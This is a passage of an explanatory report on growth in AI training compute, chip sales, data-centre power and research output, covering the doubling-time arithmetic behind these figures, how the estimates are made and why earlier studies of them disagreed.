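# Growth trends in AI computing power, energy use and research output, and what drives them

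## What the growth figures measure and how doubling times work

Researchers track the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through computing power, energy use and research output. Computing power covers both the arithmetic used to train AI models, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the chips that companies install to do that arithmetic. Energy use is the electricity that those chips and the buildings housing them consume. Research output usually means papers and patents, though some researchers include new models' scores on standard tests. All three have grown for years, and their curves can look similar on a chart.

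Some readers take the similarity as a sign that a common driver makes several series grow and so speeds up AI as a whole. Computing power is the usual candidate. *Trends in AI*, a statistics dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", meaning more computing power, electricity and data. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) applies a similar idea to energy. It projects that world energy demand will grow exponentially and that AI will dominate this growth, and it attributes AI's own growth mainly to advances in computing power and the spread of cloud infrastructure.

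*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development between 2018 and 2025 with the time horizon of its AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both quantities form roughly straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and the paper's theoretical model then implies that the growth rate of the time horizon is causally proportional to the growth rate of computing power. The causal claim depends on that theoretical model, because the two straight lines alone could not establish it.

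Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, asked whether computing power is the only factor that matters. Their long-run data give some reason to doubt that it is. The production of papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. Curves that look alike can show growth rates that differ fivefold, because authors scale each chart to fit its data. Comparing them properly requires a common unit of growth.

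### Growth factors and doubling times

The growth factor, g, is the ratio between a quantity's size at the end of a year and its size at the start. A quantity that begins at N and grows steadily reaches N × g^t after t years. It has doubled at the time T for which g^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln g = ln 2, and therefore

T = ln 2 / ln g

with T in years and ln 2 equal to about 0.693. Three cases show the range.

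| Growth factor | ln g | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.609 | 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years (5.2 months) | 3,125x |
| 2.5x a year | 0.916 | 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years (9.1 months) | 98x |
| 1.17x a year | 0.157 | 0.693 / 0.157 = 4.4 years (53 months) | 2.2x |

Epoch AI puts growth in the training compute (the total FLOP used to train one model) of leading language models at 5x a year since 2020, and growth in the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5x a year since 2024. The factor of 1.17 represents a slower series that grows 17% a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a roughly correct doubling time at that pace, 4.1 years. This shortcut is inaccurate for fast growth. Growth of 5x a year is a 400% rise, for which the shortcut gives a doubling time of two months instead of the correct five.

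Conversely, a doubling time of T years means an annual growth factor of g = 2^(1/T), so a doubling time of seven months corresponds to 2^(12/7), or 3.3x a year. Some authors prefer a continuous rate r. For example, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* uses the formula D(t) = D(0) exp(rt) for energy demand, where r is ln g and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. Epoch AI also gives growth in orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of g, so 5x is 0.7 and 2.5x is 0.4. Logarithmic rates are convenient because they can be added where growth factors have to be multiplied.

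Some series have no meaningful doubling time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. That is growth by a constant amount, and its percentage rate depends on where the scale sets zero. Shares cannot keep doubling because they cannot exceed 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the proportion of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use went from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Those figures imply a doubling every six weeks, which would take the share to 100% in another three months.

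### Fitting a straight line to logarithms

A growth rate calculated from only the first and last observations can be skewed by an unusual value at either end. Analysts therefore use every observation and take its logarithm. This turns steady exponential growth, N × g^t, into ln N + t × ln g, a straight line with slope ln g. Ordinary regression finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, and raising e to the power of its slope gives the growth factor, g.

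Epoch AI converted each quarter's AI chip sales from 2022 to 2025 into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, and fitted a line to the logarithms. The result was growth of 3.3x a year (90% confidence interval 2.7x to 4.1x), or a doubling time of seven months (six to eight). The interval comes from the standard error of the slope, which reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line. It doesn't account for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape.

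That assumption matters here because Epoch AI later split the period and estimated that quarterly additions grew roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024. The earlier 3.3x falls between them, as expected when a single growth rate is fitted to a period in which growth slowed.

The record for the largest AI data centre shows how endpoints affect a doubling time. Epoch AI's list of record-holders begins at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and reaches 760,000 in May 2026. Those two points alone give a doubling time of 6.6 months. Epoch's fitted line starts higher, at about 93,000, so it rises a little less steeply and doubles every seven months. The gap is small here, but it can easily be larger with a dozen observations or fewer.

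### Steady growth and acceleration

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 2.5x a year gains 150 in the first year and 375 in the second. People often call such growth accelerating because the yearly additions get bigger, but the proportional rate is constant, and the larger gain doesn't require a new cause. For the common-driver claim, acceleration means that the doubling time shortens, so the line on the chart bends upwards.

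The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives historical analogues for AI progress that continues at its rapid pace and for progress that accelerates. The first is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. The second is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new sequencing methods arrived.

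Growth can also be fast while it is slowing. Chip additions grew 6x in 2023, doubling every 4.6 months; at 2.5x, the doubling time is about nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rate of each part stays constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if current trends last until AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, AI research effort would keep growing by at least 25x a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that human effort stays constant and AI effort grows 25x every year. Combined effort then grows 1.9x in the year before the two are equal, 13x in the year after, and 24x in the year after that. The total's doubling time falls sharply, although AI effort has doubled every 2.6 months throughout.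 A change in a total's growth rate may therefore come from a change in its composition rather than from a new cause.

Several steep, straight, parallel lines are therefore not evidence that anything is speeding up. At most, they could be evidence that the steady growth has a shared cause.

### What each series counts

Two series with the same label may count different things, and stocks and flows are the easiest to confuse. The cars on a country's roads are a stock, and the cars sold there this year are a flow. In AI, the stock is the computing capacity of all installed chips, and the flow is the capacity that chip-makers sell in a quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7x on the year before. Stock and flow grow by the same factor only after the flow has grown steadily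 for some time. If chip sales levelled off, the stock would still rise for years, but by a smaller percentage each year. Epoch AI's 3.3x figure comes from a regression on quarterly sales, a flow, but the headline presents it as growth in total available capacity, a stock.

Totals differ from frontier series, which include only the largest or best case at each date. The height of a city's tallest building over time, for example, is a frontier series. Sites belonging to five companies held the record for the largest AI data centre in under two years. That record can jump when one firm gathers its chips in one place, even if the world has no more chips than before. A frontier can grow faster than the total for a while, but not indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading laboratories together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the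 world total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80% of it, and after that they could grow little faster than everyone else.

Equal doubling times mean little if the series measure different kinds of things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Quarterly chip sales are also currently doubling every nine months, but that figure tracks worldwide sales in each quarter, while the supercomputer figure tracks individual record-setting machines.

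Power is the rate of electricity use, in watts, and energy is the amount used over time, in watt-hours. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, while a 10-watt lamp left on for a day uses 240. Most figures for AI data centres are for power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Running at full power for a year, that hardware would use about 9.1 terawatt-hours. To estimate a whole site's peak power, including cooling, Epoch AI multiplies the hardware figure by about 1.2 for operators such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, in Memphis, first by computing capacity, although it has less power than New Carlisle.

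Growth figures can measure capacity, which is the most that equipment could do, or use, which is what it actually does. A data centre's power capacity is the most it can draw, and many draw less at least some of the time. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Training compute is a measure of use, since a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses twice the FLOP. Capacity and use grow at the same rate only while the share of equipment in use and the hours it runs stay constant.

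### Why two series may rise together

Once the series are comparable, a parallel rise still has five possible explanations, and more than one can hold for the same pair.

- The series may have a link by definition, which predicts that their growth factors obey an identity whatever the causes of growth. Power capacity, for example, equals computing capacity divided by energy efficiency, the computing power delivered per watt. The seven-month doubling of the record for computing capacity in one data centre is growth of 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives ten months for the record in power capacity, or 2.3x. Dividing one by the other leaves 1.43, close to the yearly gain of roughly 40% in hardware energy efficiency that Epoch reports, although different sites can hold the two records. The agreement is a check on the bookkeeping and carries no news about causes.

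- One series may cause the other, in which case an outside shock to the cause, such as a chip shortage, should change the effect afterwards. The two growth rates need not be equal. In the model of Douglas and Verstyuk, research output depends on computing resources raised to the power 0.2 and on the number of researchers raised to the power 0.8. Computing that doubles every two years then doubles output only every ten, if the number of researchers stays the same.

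- Both may share a cause, such as investment. A change in that cause should move both series, while a change that affects only one of them should leave the other alone.

- Each may feed the other, so that a boost to either one raises the later growth of both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the contribution of AI systems to AI research among the best evidence for acceleration. Feedback does not guarantee acceleration, though. If each series grows in simple proportion to the size of the other, both settle at the same constant doubling time, and doubling times keep shortening only when the returns are stronger than proportional.

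- The likeness may be coincidence, since any two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly. Coincidence predicts that once analysts remove the trends, a year in which one series runs ahead of its usual path will be no more likely than any other to be a good year for the other.

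## Computing power used to train individual models

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales or data-centre power. Developers rarely publish a model's total, so researchers work it out from other details. The growth rate they find depends heavily on which models they include.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One way is to count operations. A language model consists of numerical parameters, and training adjusts them to fit a large body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, while the model computes its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 FLOP more. Training compute is therefore approximately

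C = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token counts again each time the training run repeats it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation

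Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists reported rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

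OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applies both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Its developers passed 1.2 million images through it 90 times. With 2 FLOP per pair, and a factor of 3 to include the adjustment of the parameters, the count is

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 = 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

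The developers also reported that training took five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Taking 5.5 days (475,200 seconds) and assuming 33% utilisation gives

2 × 475,200 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

Agreement this close is partly luck, since the utilisation rate is a guess and OpenAI aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

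When developers disclose too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves relating scores to training compute for models for which it has both, then uses those curves to infer the undisclosed compute. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

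Epoch AI also grades its estimates, expecting a "confident" value to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10, and a "speculative" one within about 31. At growth of 5x a year, an error of 31x equals just over two years of growth. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

### Why early studies disagreed

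Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute for 15 systems. They chose well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time and were described in enough detail to make an estimate. Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, with a fitted doubling time of 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could well continue for several years, but Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

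Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of more than 500x. Lyzhov also estimated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero.

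*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems dating back to 1952. Each had advanced the state of the art and was also notable, for example for having more than 1,000 citations. The computing power used for training grew roughly in line with Moore's law until about 2010, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) began to spread, and much faster afterwards. Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 barely changed the result.

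Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large models beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used roughly 100 or more times as much computation as other notable systems of their time, but the amount they used appeared to grow more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the group out by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

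| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x a year |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's list plus seven later models | 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 1.4x a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 notable systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5x a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 notable systems, excluding the very large | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x a year |
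| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x a year |

AlphaGo Zero explains much of the conflict between OpenAI and Lyzhov. Its training used an exceptional amount of computing power for 2017, mostly because DeepMind generated the training data by having it play enormous numbers of simulated games. A trend line comes out too steep if it ends near AlphaGo Zero and too flat if it starts there. Sevilla and colleagues similarly argued that both earlier analyses had fitted a single trend to a small sample that mixed ordinary systems with very large ones.

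A 2024 update by Epoch AI, with three times as many estimates, found that training compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when released. That figure excludes two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them reduces it to 3.3x.

The update also found that growth looks faster when only language models are counted. The computing power used to train notable language models grew 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024, about twice as fast as for notable AI models in general. Much of this growth was catching up, because language models started small and reached the size of the largest AI systems only around 2020. Growth for the ten largest language models then slowed to about 5x a year.

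### The current rate

On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x, or a doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Starting in 2020 leaves out most of the catch-up period.

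The estimated growth rate doesn't depend much on which models are counted. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 across all notable models. In the 2024 update, the compute used to train the top models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grew 5x to 7x a year at each company.

Even large errors in individual estimates change the growth rate fairly little, because the total increase is so large. Training compute at the frontier has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If every recent estimate were three times too high and the 2020 estimates were correct, the true increase would be about 3,300-fold, and annual growth would fall from 5x to about 4.1x. Random errors would largely cancel out in a fitted line, but an error that grew as companies became more secretive would not.

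In 2024, Epoch AI tested the 5x rate by projecting forwards from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At 4x to 5x growth a year, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, was 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The match is encouraging, but the GPT-4 estimate is graded speculative, so a mismatch would hardly have counted against the projection.

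Growth in training compute shows little sign of acceleration since 2010. For notable models up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that neither a faster recent rate nor continuous acceleration fitted the data reliably better than a constant growth rate, though it could not rule out acceleration. Growth in compute for the largest models slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning projects were small compared with the computing available, so they could expand quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, but it is not confident in that explanation.

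### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using 63 models released since 2018 that were in the top ten when they came out. Not every model had data on every factor.

| Factor | Yearly growth (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
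| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50x to 1.91x) | 41% |
| Length of training run | 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x) | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x) | 27% |

Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For the number of chips, ln 1.69 is 0.52 and the sum is 1.29, so the share is 41%.

Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.65x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers might disclose the number of chips for one model and only the training time for another. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x a year, and the difference from the direct measure was not statistically significant. Better utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1x a year in the 22 models with data, too few for Epoch AI to include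 it in the main calculation.

Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system trained on 800 chips in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 in 2024. The increase is only 1.46x a year, but Google trained Gemini Ultra on a larger cluster whose exact size it has not disclosed.

This breakdown makes training compute easier to compare with other series, though it doesn't show why training compute grew. Chip numbers and chip speed together grew 2.4x a year, and only this part of the growth requires more hardware capacity. Longer runs also use more energy, but they need no additional chips or power lines. A third of the growth in training compute therefore has no direct counterpart in chip sales or data-centre power.

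### Why training runs may stop getting longer

Longer training runs cannot add to the growth in computing power indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x). It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, because a developer who starts early commits to chips and methods that soon become outdated.

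A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and begins training L years before it. A longer run provides more computing time in proportion to L. An earlier start also means less efficient hardware and methods, by a factor of e^(−rL), where r is their combined continuous rate of improvement. The useful computation per dollar is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

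which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI puts improvement in hardware price-performance at 1.35x a year and in algorithmic efficiency, the saving in computation due to better methods, at 3x. So r = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, frontier training runs would reach that length in May 2027. The 90% interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If methods improved 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula would give a limit of under six months.

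If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could compensate by using more chips, either in larger clusters or in several clusters at once. The limit on run length is economic, so a developer with a good reason to train for a year could still do it.

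### Closed models and research computing

Estimates of training compute have become harder to check as models have become more commercially important. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run, but had compute estimates for only 44. If the missing models include some of the largest, smaller ones take their places in the top five, and measured growth is too low.

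According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grew 5x a year after that, the largest in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Informal guesses for closed models released in 2026 are closer to 10^27, but outsiders do not know how many chips or how much data were used to train them, so they cannot tell whether growth has slowed or the guesses are too low.

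Each earlier GPT generation was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of training compute to keep up. But Epoch AI estimates that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI could get more from additional training after the main run, and market pressure left it little time to scale up that approach. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the increase in training compute.

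Figures for training compute cover only a model's final run, but developers also use chips for experiments, trial runs and models they never release. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total computation than developing GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

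Final training runs probably use a minority of research computing power. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50 and the chip sustains 35% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, OpenAI's $5 billion budget would have bought about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024, five times as much as the largest known training run used. The price and utilisation are assumptions, and the budget may have covered several final runs, so this gives only a rough idea of the share.

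Data on total research computing over time would be more useful for testing whether computing power drives research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced the first estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Until such estimates cover several years, changes in the computing power used for final training runs are weak evidence of how much AI researchers have.

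## Computing capacity counted from chip sales and data-centre surveys

The world's supply of AI chips is easier to track than the computation used in any one training run, because chip-makers publish accounts and large data centres are hard to conceal. Researchers either add up chip sales or survey the data centres where companies install the chips. Most estimates put growth in computing capacity between 2.5x and 3.3x a year, well below the 5x a year for training compute.

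### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip-makers rarely publish how many AI chips they have sold, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the number from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits this between chip models using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price.

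In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 each, which implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips. To add different models together, it converts each to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) per second by that of an H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and the older A100 as 0.3. The quarter's Blackwell sales therefore come to roughly 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents.

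Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its total in H100-equivalents was only about 7% lower than Huang's, but it overestimated sales of the older chips and underestimated sales of the newer ones, so it may have slightly understated growth.

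Huang's figures are no longer an independent test of the model, because Epoch AI has adjusted its price assumptions to fit them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that made the model's Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the bug alone would have raised estimated Hopper sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI also raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

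Estimates for other makers need more guesswork. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google, then works out a price per chip from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its estimates of the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

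The largest known error was in Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of them by the end of 2025, partly by working backwards from two large data centres that use them. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the overestimate was about 740,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 5% of the 15 million in the first release of the data, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

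### How much growth in chip sales has slowed

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly chip sales had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Its October estimate was 2.5x a year, but that covers only the period since 2024, so the lower figure does not mean that growth slowed during 2026.

The January release included sales for each quarter, which makes it possible to apply the later starting date to the earlier data. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, those sales fit a growth rate of 2.7x a year. The share of the difference that comes from the change of period is

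ln(3.3 / 2.7) / ln(3.3 / 2.5) = 0.20 / 0.28 = 0.7

or about 70%. The remaining step, from 2.7x to 2.5x, could reflect slower growth after September 2025, but it could also come from revisions such as the one to Amazon's chips.

This split is approximate because the January data end with a quarter that Epoch AI marks as incomplete. A fit that includes that quarter gives 3.4x for the whole period, close to the published rate, while a fit to only the complete quarters gives 3.9x. If 3.9x is the starting point, the change of period explains about 80% of the difference.

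Growth slowed after 2023, but changes in the data's coverage make it hard to tell when. Sales data begin in early 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for all other makers, so the total jumps whenever a maker is added. The last column below counts only makers with data for both years.

| Third quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Growth on a year earlier | Growth for the same makers |
|---|---|---|---|
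| 2022 | 74,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3x | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5x | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9x | 2.9x |

For the same makers, growth dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024 and then held roughly steady. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to Nvidia meeting the demand for computing that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with its new H100 chip.

Counting only Nvidia and Google lowers the rate fitted to the complete quarters from 3.9x to 3.5x. Epoch AI expected that leaving out the other makers would have little effect, because they accounted for less than 10% of chip production as of early 2024. That share is correct for cumulative production in its data, but the regression uses quarterly sales, and those makers supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024.

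The signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant, and by July 2026 Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next generation of chips. In November, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs had doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chip models. Jumps of this size make it hard to detect a change in trend from a few quarters of data.

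### From yearly sales to installed capacity

Each year's chip sales add to the stock already installed. If nobody retires old chips, the stock's growth factor over a year is

1 + (sales during the year / stock at the start of the year)

Suppose that sales have grown by a constant factor g for a long time and that F is the latest year's sales. Earlier years' sales were F/g, F/g² and so on, so the total stock is

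F + F/g + F/g² + … = F × g / (g − 1)

The stock is then a fixed multiple of the latest year's sales, so both grow by the same factor. If that factor is 2.5x a year, the multiple is 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.67.

A surge in sales breaks this relationship for a few years. In the example below, annual sales have doubled every year to reach 1 unit, so the stock is 2 units. Sales then jump sixfold in one year and grow 2.5x a year after that.

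| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2x | 2 | 2x |
| 1 | 6 | 6x | 8 | 4x |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5x | 23 | 2.9x |
| 3 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 60.5 | 2.6x |
| 4 | 93.8 | 2.5x | 154.3 | 2.5x |

During the surge in sales, the installed stock grows more slowly than sales because it includes older chips. The surge alone explains why the stock then grows faster than sales for a while, since one year's sales are still large compared with everything installed before.

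The real data follow the same pattern. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales in Epoch AI's January data grew 2.9x, while cumulative sales grew 3.3x. Epoch AI's estimates for calendar 2025 show a similar gap. A difference in growth between the stock of chips and a flow such as yearly spending could therefore be only a delayed effect of 2023.

Retired chips make little difference to the total while growth is this fast. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years. After several years of growth at 2.5x a year, chips more than four years old would account for 1 / 2.5⁴, or under 3%, of all the computing power ever sold.

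Epoch AI estimated earlier that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. That period includes the 2023 surge, so growth before the surge must have been slower than 2.3x a year. Growth since 2024, at 2.5x a year, is slower than in 2023 but faster than before the surge.

### Surveys of AI supercomputers

Sales figures do not show where chips end up, so researchers have to find individual systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, defines an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, and found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025.

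The growth estimate uses only the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. Performance, meaning the chips' combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, grew 2.5x a year (90% confidence interval 2.4x to 2.7x). The number of chips in each system grew 1.6x a year, and so did the performance of each chip. Chips in general improved by about 1.4x a year, but those in the leading systems improved faster because these systems tend to use the newest models. Performance grew 2.7x a year for company-owned systems and 1.9x for public-sector systems.

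The narrow confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with about 28,000 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and over 50 times Summit's performance. Leading performance therefore grew by only 1.9x a year over about six years.

The fitted rate is higher because Summit and several other early systems were far above the trend line. Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether these remained the largest systems until 2021 or whether the survey had missed others. True growth was slower than 2.5x if the survey missed large systems from the early years, and faster if it missed recent ones.

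Such gaps are likely, since the survey covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The low coverage matters more because the survey missed about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. It includes few of Google's systems because Google publishes little about where it uses its TPUs.

### The largest data centre

Epoch AI surveys data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. A few owners disclose their chips. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates how much power the site can draw, then multiplies this by the energy efficiency of the chips its owner mostly buys to estimate computing capacity. Colossus, for example, needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a site with similar equipment and 600 megawatts would hold about 400,000 chips.

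Epoch AI calculates most of its computing capacity figures from power figures, so the two automatically rise together. Their shared growth is therefore not evidence that the same factor drives both.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, but this estimate is based on only ten observations. Epoch AI tested it with 1,000 simulations that randomly varied each site's capacity and opening date within plausible limits. The middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. This range includes the 2.5x growth in quarterly chip sales, so it is unclear whether the largest sites are growing faster than the chip supply.

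The survey covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it probably found most of the record-holders, though it may have missed one outside the United States.

Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and expected no much larger site until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site would then reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If those plans hold, the capacity of the largest site will barely grow for over a year, but its average growth from August 2024 will still be 3.1x a year. Worldwide computing capacity could keep growing in the meantime, since companies can fill many smaller sites while they build the next very large one.

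The largest data centre is not necessarily the largest system for training one model. An owner can divide a data centre between several users, and a developer can link several sites for a single training run, though Epoch AI thinks linking sites this way is still uncommon.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

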